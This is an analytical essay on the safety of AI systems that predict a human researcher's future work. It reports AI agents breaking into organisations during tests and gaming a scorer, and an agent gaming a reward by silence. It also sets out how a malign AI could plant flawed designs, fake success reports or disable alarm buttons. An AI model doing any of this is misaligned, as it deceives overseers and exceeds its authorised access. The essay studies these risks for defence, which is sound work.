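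This AI would be working in its own world to affect a different one. Whether that makes sense depends on a problem called counterfactual mugging, which decision theorists dispute. Someone whose predictions are always right tosses a fair coin. On heads, he asks you for $100. On tails, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads. Paying now gains you nothing, but before the toss, being someone who would pay is worth $4,950 on average. An AI that would refuse to pay would probably also see no point in writing for a 2026 that isn't its own, but one that would pay might well write the manuscript if its goals extend to other worlds, and a few pages of text would take it very little effort.

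The AI might also be unable to tell which world it is in. If the model predicts the AI by working through its reasoning in detail, that reasoning takes place inside the model in 2026, from the same evidence that a real AI would have in 2036. Let p be the probability that the AI assigns to being the predicted copy, G the value to it of influencing 2026, and c the cost of writing the harmful manuscript if it is really in 2036. It should write the manuscript if

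p × G > (1 − p) × c.

If G is 10,000 times c, p only has to exceed about 0.01%. For an AI that already controls the world, c may be close to zero. This motive doesn't depend on goals that extend to other worlds, because the AI might be acting in the only world it cares about.

A model would probably take shortcuts instead of working through an AI's reasoning step by step. There would then be no predicted copy that could mistake itself for the original. But the AI of 2036 may not know how the model of 2026 worked, and might still give some weight to the possibility that it is a copy. If that leads it to write a harmful manuscript, a model whose shortcuts are accurate will predict a harmful manuscript.

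Predicted people could become suspicious too. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a company that makes decisions by having a model predict an interview with a successful executive such as Bill Gates. The predicted Gates might realise from the questions that someone is using his answers to run a company, and it isn't clear how he would react. Hubinger and colleagues think the model could keep predicted people from noticing such clues, although this may make the prediction less accurate. A powerful AI would presumably search for clues much more carefully than Gates would.

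Both motives rest on speculation about how a malign AI would make decisions, but the manuscript could do harm in 2026 even if the AI had no interest in that year. Suppose the AI's control is still secret in 2036, and the users had asked for the design of a safe AI system. The impostor writes a design for readers in 2036, with a hidden flaw that makes anything built from it serve the impostor's goals. Readers in 2026 get the same design, and they have ten years less experience in finding such flaws. Some tricks would fail in 2026, for example an attack on software that doesn't exist yet, but a flawed design or a persuasive argument might work just as well.

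This is the most convincing support for the fourth premise, because it only requires the AI to behave in 2036 as hostile AIs are generally expected to behave. It also suggests that the danger is greatest while the AI is still hiding. An AI that has openly won has nobody left to fool, so unless it has one of the more exotic motives, the predicted manuscript might be blank or gibberish. An AI in hiding has a reason to keep doing the mathematician's work well. If the question is a conjecture with no practical use, the AI's safest choice may be to hand in a correct proof. The dangerous questions are those whose answers give somebody power, such as how to design an AI system or secure a computer network. These include many of the questions that alignment researchers would most like to ask.

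Hubinger and colleagues accept that many malign AIs wouldn't care about fooling us, but think the danger exists as long as some would. This overstates the problem a little for a plain prediction, because if only one malign AI in a hundred has the motive, the attack is a hundred times less likely than if they all did. But when users ask for a document that claims to solve alignment, the request mostly excludes the uninterested AIs, because they wouldn't write one. The remaining AIs are more likely to have a reason for writing it.

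### Can people avoid acting on it?

A bad manuscript can do harm in 2026 only if somebody reads or uses it, so users could try to identify such manuscripts and discard them. Kosoy suggests giving the predicted users a button that means "malign AI is attacking". If the mathematician sees an attack coming in the predicted 2033, she presses the button. The model then returns an alarm instead of a manuscript, and the users in 2026 discard that sample.

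Kosoy adds that the button doesn't protect against a surprise takeover, in which nobody gets the chance to press it. Suppose that a malign AI controls the output in 10% of histories, that people press the button in time in 90% of those, and that there are no false alarms. Of every 1,000 sampled manuscripts, 900 are clean, 90 carry an alarm, and 10 are bad but carry no alarm. After the users discard the 90 with alarms, 10 of the remaining 910 are bad, or about 1.1%. If people press the button in time in only half of the histories that a malign AI controls, the figure is 5.3%.

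Reducing the risk from 10% to 1.1% would be very useful. But the remaining bad manuscripts all come from AIs that took everyone by surprise. Those AIs are probably more capable than the ones that set off the alarm, and their manuscripts are probably better at deceiving people.

A different kind of alarm wouldn't fully solve this problem. The mathematician could send a message every morning to confirm that all is well, so that silence counts as an alarm, but an AI that controls her accounts could send the messages itself. Hubinger and colleagues explain that users can ask for a world in which certain observations appear, but not directly for one in which certain facts are true. Observing an unpressed button, for example, is consistent with both a peaceful decade and one in which an AI disabled the button.

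The users could instead check the manuscript itself. If it contains a formal proof, a computer can verify every step, and a valid proof holds no matter who wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this will help much in general, because we don't know how to formally verify most of what we want from a powerful AI. The checking software may also have weaknesses, and people may read the output. For most of their analysis, they assume that it is always fatal to look at what a model predicts a malign superintelligence would write. This seems far too pessimistic for a checked proof, but it is a more reasonable precaution for strategic advice or the design of an AI system, where readers have little to go on except whether the text persuades them.

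People can also reduce the AI's influence by asking for less information. Suppose a malign AI controls the output in 1% of histories. If the users read one sampled manuscript, they have a 1% chance of reading whatever the AI chose to write. They could instead have the computer report only whether the mathematician recommends a particular approach in more than 20% of histories. The AI can change this answer only if the honest recommendations make up between 19% and 20% of all histories. But the users get a yes or no instead of a manuscript, so the mathematician learns whether the approach is worth trying and still has to find the proof herself.

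## Repeating a short period and handing on notes

Amplification by subjective time keeps the prediction short, so it ends long before the AI of 2034 could write the mathematician's manuscript. The model predicts the same week of her life, say the first week of November 2026, several hundred times, and only her notes pass from one run to the next. Kosoy compares this to *Groundhog Day*, the film in which a man keeps waking up on the same morning.

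Each predicted run through the week is a cycle. The date on which every cycle starts is the anchor. The notes are the written legacy. Let a be the anchor, d the length of a cycle, q the question, and Lₙ the notes at the end of cycle n, with L₀ blank. The model draws each Lₙ from

P(notes at a + d | she receives q and Lₙ₋₁ at a).

After N cycles, the users read the last set of notes. By then she has done T = N × d of thinking, but the date in her world has never passed a + d. For example, 500 cycles of one working week each add up to ten years of work, all done in the first week of November.

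The model generates a new version of the week each time, so it may rain on Tuesday in cycle 40 and not in cycle 41. A long computation she starts in one cycle is gone in the next unless she wrote down the result. A biologist couldn't run an eighteen-month experiment this way.

In return, several problems with predicting 2036 get smaller. The model doesn't have to predict what mathematics or funding will look like in ten years. The person who starts work each Monday is the one the users trust, since she hasn't spent a decade obsessed with one conjecture. Her notes could still pass on a bad idea, but she reads them afresh each time and might catch it.

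One new difficulty is that nobody has ever started a week with notes from 300 earlier weeks that she doesn't remember. The closest example in the training data is probably someone returning to an old project after a long break. The model has to predict, with little evidence, whether she would trust the notes, start over, or spend time wondering what they imply about her own existence.

### The cost of starting over

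Compared with ten continuous years, the mathematician loses time to rereading, and she loses the intuitions she can't write down. Rereading can also limit how much work she accumulates. Suppose she needs one hour to absorb the notes on 100 hours of earlier work. Once she has 50 weeks of results, reading takes half of each week. At 100 weeks it would take the whole week, so she can never get beyond about two years of accumulated work, however many cycles the model predicts. If each cycle lasts d and c is the reading time per unit of earlier work, the limit is d / c. Month-long cycles would raise it to about eight years. For weekly cycles to reach ten years, she would have to absorb the notes on each 40-hour week in under five minutes.

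This is more feasible than it sounds, because she doesn't have to reread everything. Mathematicians use theorems all the time without going through the proofs, and a textbook can compress decades of research into a term's reading. But somebody has to decide what to leave out, and the next reader can't see what is missing. If a hunch has a 99% chance of surviving each rewriting of the notes, it has a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 rewritings. At 99.9% per rewriting, the chance is 61%. She could avoid this loss by copying finished passages word for word, but then the notes get longer.

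The lost intuitions are harder to measure. If an approach feels hopeless, she could write "don't bother with this" in the notes. The next reader has the same abilities but none of the experience behind the warning, so she may waste a week checking it, or follow it when it is wrong.

### Ten minutes each

The research organisation Ought tried an extreme version of this with people. Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, describe an experiment from September to November 2018 in which 103 programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require some code. Each programmer had ten minutes, then passed a shared document and the code to somebody who had not seen the problem.

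The players started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total, and solved four. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a problem like these. The relay averaged 72 minutes per problem, so four out of 40 looks poor, but the effort was very uneven, and only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people. Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare the relay with solo work. They conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than solo work on this kind of problem, and that players might improve with practice.

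The longest chain had 41 players, who made substantial progress but failed to find a bug in one line of the code. Each player's ten minutes was too short to understand both the problem and the program. One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and needing the full ten minutes just to read it. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a job that required no understanding of the wider problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

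Players began developing remedies unprompted. Some labelled their contributions so that later players would know what to skip, and others spent their turns tidying the notes and writing out the next steps. The mathematician in Kosoy's scheme could similarly spend every tenth cycle rewriting the legacy.

Explanations in the notes may hurt as well as help. In a related experiment mentioned in the discussion under the post, people passed on strategies for using a tool. Passing on a causal theory of how the tool worked could make the next person do worse, and the researchers speculated that the theory led people to stop experimenting too soon.

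The relay was much harsher than what Kosoy has in mind. Her mathematician, working a 40-hour week, has about 240 times as long as the relay's ten minutes, and reads her own notes in her own style. Even so, one player said the relay felt a lot like coming back to a project of one's own after dropping it. The experiment gives some reason to expect trouble when reading takes up most of a cycle, but little evidence about cycles in which it takes up a tenth.

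### AI agents that continue from notes

AI agents now provide much more evidence, because their developers face the same problem. An agent can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so it does long projects over several sessions. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes Anthropic as saying that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before". Anthropic's solution was to have one agent set up the project and each later agent make some progress and leave files for the next.

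Short sessions can also change how an agent works as the end approaches. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared its limit, so the engineers added resets.

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured what the notes contribute. They interrupted a coding agent at 181 points across 75 real software problems, then had a successor continue from the same files with different amounts of information about the earlier work. These are the results when the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, did both halves:

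| What the successor received | Problems solved | Median steps taken |
|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4% | 99 |
| Files and full record of earlier work | 52.5% | 41 |
| Files and a free-form summary | 51.4% | 53 |
| Files and structured notes | 50.8% | 55 |

With notes, the successor needed a little over half as many steps as it did without them, but the share of problems solved rose by only about five percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The files already contained much of the earlier progress, and 61 of the 181 interruptions came after the first agent had solved the problem. So the notes mainly saved the successor from rediscovering things. In the mathematician's case, the files correspond to her finished lemmas, and the notes to her account of why she tried them.

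Notes also leave things out. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, gave six models 739 unfinished tasks and checked whether they respected earlier decisions and work already completed. GPT-5.4 met every requirement on 57.9% of the tasks when it saw the full history, on 52.1% with structured notes, and on 44.7% with only the most recent part of the history, cut to the same length as the notes. All six models did best with the full history and worst with only the recent part. After a single hand-over, the gap between full history and notes ranged from 1.9 to 11 percentage points. *CliffCompaction* (2026) warns that when agents summarize repeatedly, each round can distort or drop more details.

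But a full history isn't always best. In *CarryOn* (2026), a system that managed the agent's notes reached 75.7% task success, 13.3 points above agents that kept their full history. The system separates a short account of where the task stands from the detailed evidence, and makes a piece of evidence available when an action needs it. The notes in Li's experiment were a fixed text with no archive to consult, which may explain part of the difference. This suggests that the mathematician's legacy should include a few pages to read every Monday and an archive she can search.

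These comparisons are a poor guide to how much she would lose relative to ten continuous years. An agent with its full history in view has to search for the relevant part, which gets harder as the history grows, while a person who has worked on a problem for ten years doesn't have to search through a transcript of that work.

Hand-overs can also do harm when the earlier work is bad. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, had a weaker model start a coding task and a stronger one from the same company finish it. For the GPT pair, the stronger model solved 67.5% of the tasks when it saw the full record of the weaker model's work, 79.7% when it got only the edited files, and 83.7% when it did the whole task itself. When a weaker model took over from a stronger one, removing the record cut the success rate from 81.0% to 75.4%. Neither case fits the mathematician exactly, because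 she is equally able in every cycle, but her early notes do come from someone who knows less about the conjecture. If later cycles seem stuck, it might help to give some of them only the proven lemmas.

The closest match to Kosoy's design is *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025). A single model reasons in chunks of up to 8,000 tokens. After each chunk, it continues with only the question, a short piece of the opening, and about the last 4,000 tokens. On competition mathematics, a small model trained this way, with up to 24,000 tokens of reasoning in total, matched or beat one that could see its whole chain of reasoning. It also kept improving when allowed up to 128,000 tokens, about thirty chunks, while the other model stopped improving near the length it was trained on.

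Aghajohari and colleagues looked for a task where the method would fail, and chose crosswords because a solver has to keep track of every word already in the grid. On 7 × 7 puzzles, two larger models without the special training did about as well in chunks as with their full reasoning, but on 14 × 14 puzzles they did worse in chunks. A competition problem may need only the latest few steps, but ten years of research is probably more like the large crossword, with hundreds of partial results that might turn out to matter. The small model also learned what to carry over because training rewarded it for correct final answers. Training the imitator of the mathematician in the same way would make it less of an imitation.

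There is decent evidence that notes can carry a line of reasoning through a few dozen resets, but very little evidence about hundreds. Kosoy's claim that this method is weaker than continuous work seems right, but the loss may be modest for problems whose partial results are easy to state, and mathematics is close to the best case.

### How the risk adds up

The main attraction of the method is safety, so the next step is to compare the risks. Let h(t) be the takeover rate at date t, meaning the probability per year that a malign AI gains control of what the mathematician outputs. Leakage is the probability that such an AI shaped the output delivered in the present. Over a very short time dt, her chance of remaining free of the AI shrinks by a factor of 1 − h(t)dt. Multiplying these factors over T years gives exp(−∫h(t)dt), so for amplification by objective time

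leakage = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt).

During a short cycle, the rate hardly moves from its value at the anchor, h₀. The chance that a cycle stays clean is therefore exp(−h₀d). One bad cycle can be enough to spoil the result, since its notes feed into all the later ones. If attacks in different cycles are independent, the chance that all N cycles stay clean is exp(−h₀Nd), and

leakage = 1 − exp(−h₀T).

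When these risks are small, the first is close to the average future rate times T and the second is close to the present rate times T. The formulas express a claim that Kosoy makes in words, which is the reason for ranking subjective time as safer. The rates in the following table are invented for illustration, and nobody has estimated the real ones. Both rows assume 30 years of thinking.

| Rate at the anchor | Average rate over the next 30 years | Leakage, objective time | Leakage, repeated cycles |
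|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 1% a year | 26% | 3% |
| 2% a year | 0.5% a year | 14% | 45% |

The first row shows the situation Kosoy seems to have in mind, in which dangerous AI is mostly still to come. Repeating a quiet week avoids the worse years ahead. Relearning adds some risk, but not enough to change the ranking. If the mathematician spends half of every cycle reading, she needs 60 years of cycles to do 30 years of new work, and leakage rises from 3% to about 6%.

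In the second row, the anchor falls in a dangerous period, perhaps just after powerful AI has appeared and before anyone has built good defences, and the following decades are calmer. Thirty years of cycles then means repeating a week from that dangerous period about 1,500 times. So subjective time is safer only when the rate at the anchor is below the average rate over the period that the objective-time prediction would cover.

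Very long projects can reverse the order even when the present rate is low. An objective-time prediction follows a single history, so its leakage can't exceed the chance that a takeover ever happens in that history. If that chance is 20%, 1,000 years of thinking has a leakage of at most 20%. With independent cycles, leakage tends to 100% as the number of cycles grows. At 0.1% a year, it passes 20% after about 223 years of thinking and reaches 63% after 1,000. A predicted team of 50 people working for 20 years also does 1,000 years of thinking but is exposed for only 20 years, so if a problem can be divided, it matters a great deal whether the work goes into more people or more cycles.

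The formula for cycles also leaves out the possibility that a malign AI already controls the mathematician's output when a cycle begins. Suppose the model assigns this a probability of 0.01% and samples independently each cycle. Over 1,500 weekly cycles, the chance that at least one starts this way is 14%. Over 360 monthly cycles, it is 3.5%. An objective-time prediction would sample only once, for a risk of 0.01%. This part of the risk depends on the number of cycles, not their total length, which is a reason not to make each cycle too short.

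### When one attack tells you about the others

These figures for repeated cycles assume that attacks are independent, and Kosoy's follow-up of 29 March 2021 explains when that is reasonable. Suppose we think there is a 0.1% chance that a malign AI successfully attacks during a cycle, and the model knows no more about it than we do. The model then in effect rolls a thousand-sided die for each cycle. Over 1,000 cycles, the chance that no attack succeeds is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of failure is about 63%. Kosoy's comment gives 37% as the chance of failure, which seems to be a slip.

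Now suppose the model can predict with certainty whether an attack would succeed in that week, while we still think the chance is 0.1%. Then either all 1,000 cycles fail or none do, so the chance of any failure is 0.1%.

In an intermediate case, the model might know whether some laboratory is about to lose control of a system. We think there is a 10% chance that one is. If so, each cycle has a 1% risk of failure, and otherwise the risk is zero. Our estimate for a single cycle is still 0.1%. Over 1,000 cycles, a failure is almost certain if a laboratory is about to lose control and impossible if not, so the total risk is about 10%.

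| What the model knows about the anchor week | Chance of at least one successful attack in 1,000 cycles |
|---|---|
| No more than we do | 63% |
| Whether the risk is 1% per cycle or zero | 10% |
| Whether an attack would succeed | 0.1% |

In general, if p is the risk per cycle given the model's information, the chance of failure over N cycles is the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ over our uncertainty about p. This function rises steeply and then flattens out as p increases, so spreading p between very low and very high values reduces the average. The extra information bunches the failures together without making any single cycle safer. This helps because a thousand bad cycles do little more damage than one.

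Kosoy therefore recommends giving the model extra information about the outside world, even if the mathematician's problem doesn't require it. Security audits of AI companies would be an obvious choice. It also follows that leakage doesn't always approach 100% as cycles accumulate. In the middle case it would stop at 10%, however long the mathematician worked.

In practice the model will never be completely certain. Whether an attack succeeds may depend on whether somebody opens an email on Wednesday, which no audit can reveal. The cycles also differ because she has different notes in each. In cycle 300, she may write to a colleague about a result that didn't exist in cycle 1, and the rest of that week will then differ from the week in cycle 1. The bunching will be partial, and nobody knows how much of it developers could achieve.

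### Fast progress, and when to move the anchor

The March follow-up also connects this danger to takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The defenders start each cycle with the protection the world had on Monday, but the attacker can use any AI that exists by the end of the week. If the power of AI systems doubles in time D, the attacker gains a factor of 2^(d/D) over a cycle of length d.

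With a doubling time of four months, that factor is 1.04 for a cycle of one week and 8 for a cycle of one year. If power doubled every two days, it would be 11 even for a week. Kosoy thinks the defender wins when growth is very slow, because defence is probably easier. This is an assumption, and it could be wrong because an attacker needs only one weakness that the defenders missed. But the comparison between slow and fast growth doesn't depend on it. Fast growth is a reason for shorter cycles, while the time spent rereading and the risk of an AI already hidden at the anchor are reasons for longer ones. There may be no cycle length that is good in every respect.

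The predicted people could also work on defending themselves. Suppose the mathematician is a security researcher instead, and by cycle 50 her notes contain a much better way to detect malign AI. But every Monday she is back in a world where nobody has installed it. A week is too short to protect a country's networks, but it may be long enough to protect her own computer, which is why Kosoy expects early cycles to contribute more to the risk than late ones.

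Kosoy proposes letting the predicted users move the anchor forward. Suppose the rate at the anchor is 2% a year, so that 30 years of cycles would have a leakage of 45%. The researcher spends a year of cycles designing a defence. She then asks for the prediction to run forward by a calendar year while people install the defence, which cuts the takeover rate to 0.2%. She does the remaining 28 years of thinking in cycles from the new anchor. If the rate stays at 2% until the defence is in place, the total leakage is 1 − exp(−(0.02 + 0.02 + 0.056)), or about 9%.

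This works only if the defence improves faster than the danger grows. If the takeover rate would have risen to 10% during the year of installation, the chance of a takeover in that year alone would be more than 9%, and she might have been better off staying where she was. She has to make this decision with a week's knowledge of the world and whatever is in the notes. A malign AI that has got into the notes would also influence the decision, presumably by recommending a date that suits it. Developers could also put the anchor in the past, before any dangerous AI existed, but this raises separate problems.

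### What is the takeover rate now?

The ranking depends on h₀, which nobody knows. No AI has taken control of the world so far, but we can infer very little about the rate from that. If the true rate were 2% a year, the chance of four years without a takeover would be 92%. At 0.1% a year, it would be 99.6%, and even at 50% a year, it would be 14%. The record is better evidence about smaller takeovers, in which an AI secretly controls the work of one person or team. Millions of people use AI systems, so if this happened to 1% of them every year, somebody would probably have noticed.

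AI agents acted without authorisation several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly a way to find out how the test's scorer worked. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

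None of these incidents was a takeover, and it would be a mistake to convert them into an annual rate, but they show that agents can coordinate in ways their developers didn't intend. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the discovery that its own agents were probably responsible to 20 July. A one-week cycle could therefore have ended before anybody knew there was a reason to raise the alarm.

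Forecasts mostly concern when powerful AI will arrive rather than whether it will take over. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus showed a date of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. Experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gave a median of 2050, using a more demanding definition and assuming that such AI arrives before 2100. If a takeover requires AI of roughly this kind, both forecasts suggest the rate is lower in 2026 than it will be later. Kosoy's ranking is therefore probably right for an anchor in 2026.

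But no imitator in 2026 can predict a week of original mathematics by a particular person. The anchor will be the date when one can, and Kosoy notes that the takeover rate may already be considerable by then. An imitator that good might well arrive at about the same time as general AI. If the few years after that are the most dangerous, the anchor would be close to the peak in the takeover rate, and repeating that week hundreds of times could be riskier than predicting straight through to the calmer years after the peak.

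## Selecting the predictions in which people report success

Amplification by probability gives the mathematician a single ordinary week and no notes from earlier runs. At the end of the week she marks her work as a success or a failure, and the model shifts its predictions towards the weeks that end in success. In the simplest version, developers sample one predicted week after another, throw away the failures, and read the first success. They are then sampling from

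P(Y | q, success) = P(Y and success | q) / P(success | q),

where Y is what she hands in and q is the question. If she finds a proof in 1% of weeks, this takes about 100 samples on average.

Kosoy compares the method to repeated cycles with nothing passed between them. The model may need less data because it doesn't have to predict how the mathematician would react to notes from weeks she can't remember. Every sample starts from the same ordinary Monday, much like the Mondays in her records. This advantage is smaller than it looks because the model has to predict her unusually good weeks correctly. Twenty years of records contain about 1,000 weeks, of which only about ten are one-in-a-hundred weeks.

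The method is weaker because she starts over every week. Suppose the proof needs four ideas, and each has a 10% chance of coming to her within a week once she has the earlier ones. If she could keep notes, she would need about 40 weeks. Without notes, all four ideas have to come in the same week, which happens about once in 10,000 weeks.

### What selection does to the risk

Let p be the probability that a malign AI controls what she hands in at the end of the week, and s the probability that the week ends with a success mark, whoever makes it. The AI's share of the successes is then

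P(attack | success) = P(attack and success) / s ≤ p / s.

With p at 0.1% and s at 1%, the bound is 10%. For 100 independent cycles with the same p, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. The two figures are close because finding a one-in-a-hundred outcome takes about 100 draws, and each draw is another chance for an attack. This supports Kosoy's view that the two methods are about equally safe.

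But notes and selection are equally safe only for the same amount of predicted work. If the takeover rate is 0.1% a year, p is about 0.002% for one working week. In the example with four ideas, 40 cycles with notes carry a risk of about 0.08%. With selection, only one week in 10,000 is an honest success, and at that rate about 17% of the successes come from the AI. Notes are therefore much safer for any problem that the person could solve in stages.

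The AI's share reaches the bound if the AI always reports success, and it has a strong incentive to do so because developers discard the failures unread. Making the task harder therefore removes honest reports of success but not false ones. In the same way, a more impressive document is more likely to have been written by an AI. Developers can't measure p, but they can measure s by sampling. They should worry if one predicted week in a thousand ends with a report of success on a problem that everyone thought was hopeless.

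Most false successes would probably be ordinary mistakes, with no AI involved. Suppose the mathematician finds a correct proof in 1% of weeks and wrongly believes she has found one in another 5%. Five out of six selected manuscripts would then be wrong. If she hands in a formal proof, a computer could judge whether she succeeded instead.

Giving the model more information about the outside world reduces the risk here too. In the earlier case, there is a 10% chance that a laboratory is about to lose control of an AI, and p is 1% if it is and zero if it isn't. Suppose she succeeds honestly in 0.9% of weeks. If the model's information doesn't distinguish the two situations, p averages 0.1%, so 10% of the model's successes are attacks. If the information does distinguish them, the model returns an attack 53% of the time in the dangerous situation and never in the safe one, an average of about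 5%. If the information also settled whether an attack would succeed that week, the average would fall to 0.1%.

### Scores, and choosing a fraction in advance

Developers can use reinforcement learning instead of discarding every failure. They already train language models this way, adjusting a model to earn a higher reward and usually subtracting a penalty for moving away from the original model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the ideal result of such training, which multiplies each output's original probability by exp(R/β), where R is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak, Perez and Buckley show that this is a form of Bayesian updating, with the original model as the prior and the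 reward as evidence that the output is good.

For a plain mark, let R be 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training then makes every success λ = exp(1/β) times as likely relative to every failure. With p at 0.1% and s at 1%, as before, this gives:

| Boost to successes (λ) | Outputs marked as successes | Outputs written by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.2% | 0.9% |
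| 100 | 50% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 9.1% |
| No limit | 100% | 10% |

In every row, a tenth of the successes come from the AI. A weaker boost only adds more failures, which the users would probably ignore anyway.

Kosoy also allows the user to give a continuous score, which can be much worse. Suppose honest successes score 7, the AI gives itself 10, and β is 1. The AI's manuscripts then gain another factor of exp(3), or about 20, over the honest ones, and their share of the successes rises from 10% to 69%. A higher score for the AI or a smaller β would push the share close to 100%.

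Quantilization avoids this problem by using only the order of the scores. Jessica Taylor introduced it in *Quantilizers: A safer alternative to maximizers for limited optimization*, a 2016 workshop paper. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, gives the example of an AI that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from what a person might do and ranks the possibilities by score. It keeps the best fraction φ, measured by probability, and picks one of those possibilities at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

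Selection makes no outcome more than 1/φ times as likely as it was. If an attack originally had probability p, its probability after selection is at most p/φ, whatever score the AI gives itself. Likewise, if the expected harm in an ordinary week is c, the expected harm in the selected week is at most c/φ. This is reassuring only if ordinary weeks are very safe to begin with, and if the kind of week that occurs once in 1/φ weeks is good enough for the task.

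Quantilizing and selecting for success are the same when the score is only a mark and φ equals s, but they differ on hard problems. If she solves a problem in only one week in a million and p is 0.1%, developers who select for success will almost certainly read the AI's manuscript. If they instead quantilize with φ at 1%, they read it at most 10% of the time. The rest of the time, they nearly always get one of her better failed attempts, which may still contain a useful lemma.

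### Many short selections

The bound p/φ is uninformative once φ is as small as p, because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. If p is 0.1%, a quantilizer can't usefully select outcomes rarer than one in a thousand, and that isn't enough selection to get a proof that would take ten years from an afternoon's work.

On 17 March 2021, Kosoy proposed Hippocratic timeline-driven learning as a way around this. The name alludes to the doctor's rule of doing no harm. The system makes many short selections instead of one long one, and a user who is probably still uncorrupted judges each of them.

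Suppose a project takes ten weeks, and a malign AI would take control at some point in 0.1% of ordinary histories, or about 0.01% per week. Selecting the best tenth of outcomes every week for ten weeks narrows the possibilities as much as a single selection with φ = 10⁻¹⁰. For the single selection, p/φ is ten million, so the bound doesn't rule out any probability of takeover. For the weekly selections, the bound is 0.01% / 0.1 = 0.1% per week, or at most about 1% in total.

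The difference comes from how many honest outcomes the AI has to compete with. If developers judge only complete histories, an AI that takes over in week three competes for a place among the best one in ten billion, where honest histories are extremely rare. If they select every week, it competes with the best tenth of ordinary weeks, which are common.

This calculation assumes that the takeover risk stays at 0.01% in each new week, even though selection has influenced the earlier weeks. It also assumes that the user can judge half-finished work. Charlie Steiner raised objections to the proposal about chess and iterated selection.

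It is easy to judge who won a chess game but hard to judge a position after five moves. An amateur who picks the best-looking position every five moves might reject a sacrifice that would win the game twenty moves later. Selecting complete games by their result would keep that sacrifice. Similarly, the mathematician might give a low rating to a week of ugly calculations, even though she would need them in week eight. Selecting over short periods can therefore improve her work only as far as she can recognise progress, which may not be very far in original research.

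Repeated selection can also build up small biases that are too common for the bound to help with. Suppose 5% of her ordinary weeks leave her slightly too confident in her own approach, and those weeks all get high marks because she does the marking. Selecting the best tenth raises their share to 50%. Over ten weeks she would have about five of them, compared with half a week on average without selection. By week ten she would be a noticeably worse judge, even though no malign AI is involved and no single week looks alarming. Someone else could do the marking, but the selection would then favour weeks that impress that person.

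### When the imitator's own mistakes are what selection finds

In practice, the p in these bounds is the probability the model assigns to something bad. If the model assigns a 0.1% chance to the mathematician doing something she would never do, selection can raise that chance to 10% just as easily as if it were accurate. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, for reinforcement learning with a limit on how far the new policy may move from an imitator.

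They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(π‖β) is the average of log(π/β) over what the policy π does, so it is large when π often does things to which β assigns very low probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Selecting the best fraction φ gives a KL divergence of ln(1/φ) nats, which is 4.6 nats for the best 1% and 10 nats for roughly the best one in 22,000.

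Training an imitator makes KL(person‖imitator) small, so the imitator gives a reasonable probability to whatever the person is likely to do. Safety calls for a small KL(new policy‖person), so that the new policy doesn't do things the person wouldn't. Either divergence can be small while the other is large. Suppose the mathematician never fabricates a proof, but the imitator gives fabrication a 1% chance. A policy that fabricates 1% of the time can match the imitator exactly, yet KL(policy‖mathematician) is infinite.

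Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideal Bayesian imitator can have this problem. Such an imitator considers every computable description of the person and gives more weight to shorter ones. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Take any description of the mathematician that fits the data, and some simple event that has never happened before.
2. Write a second description that says she behaves in the same way until that event, and afterwards does whatever earns the most reward.
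3. The second description is longer by some number of bits, Δ, and fits all past data equally well. The imitator therefore has to give it at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.
4. Once the event happens, a reward-seeking policy can follow the second description at a total cost of about Δ bits of KL divergence.

If Δ is 20, the strange description gets about a millionth of the weight, and a policy needs about 14 nats to adopt it. The result holds no matter how trustworthy the mathematician is. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows extremely slowly. The theorem doesn't apply directly to any real model because an ideal Bayesian imitator can't be computed.

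Their experiment tests part of the argument. An agent based on the language model Mixtral played a teacher, the original Mixtral played the student, and the agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The agent had a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so the agent learned to say nothing until the student fell silent too. It used most of its budget in the first few turns, after which staying silent used very little. With 10 nats, the agent tried the same thing with moderate success. GPT-3.5-turbo compared the transcripts and preferred the original model's teacher to the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time.

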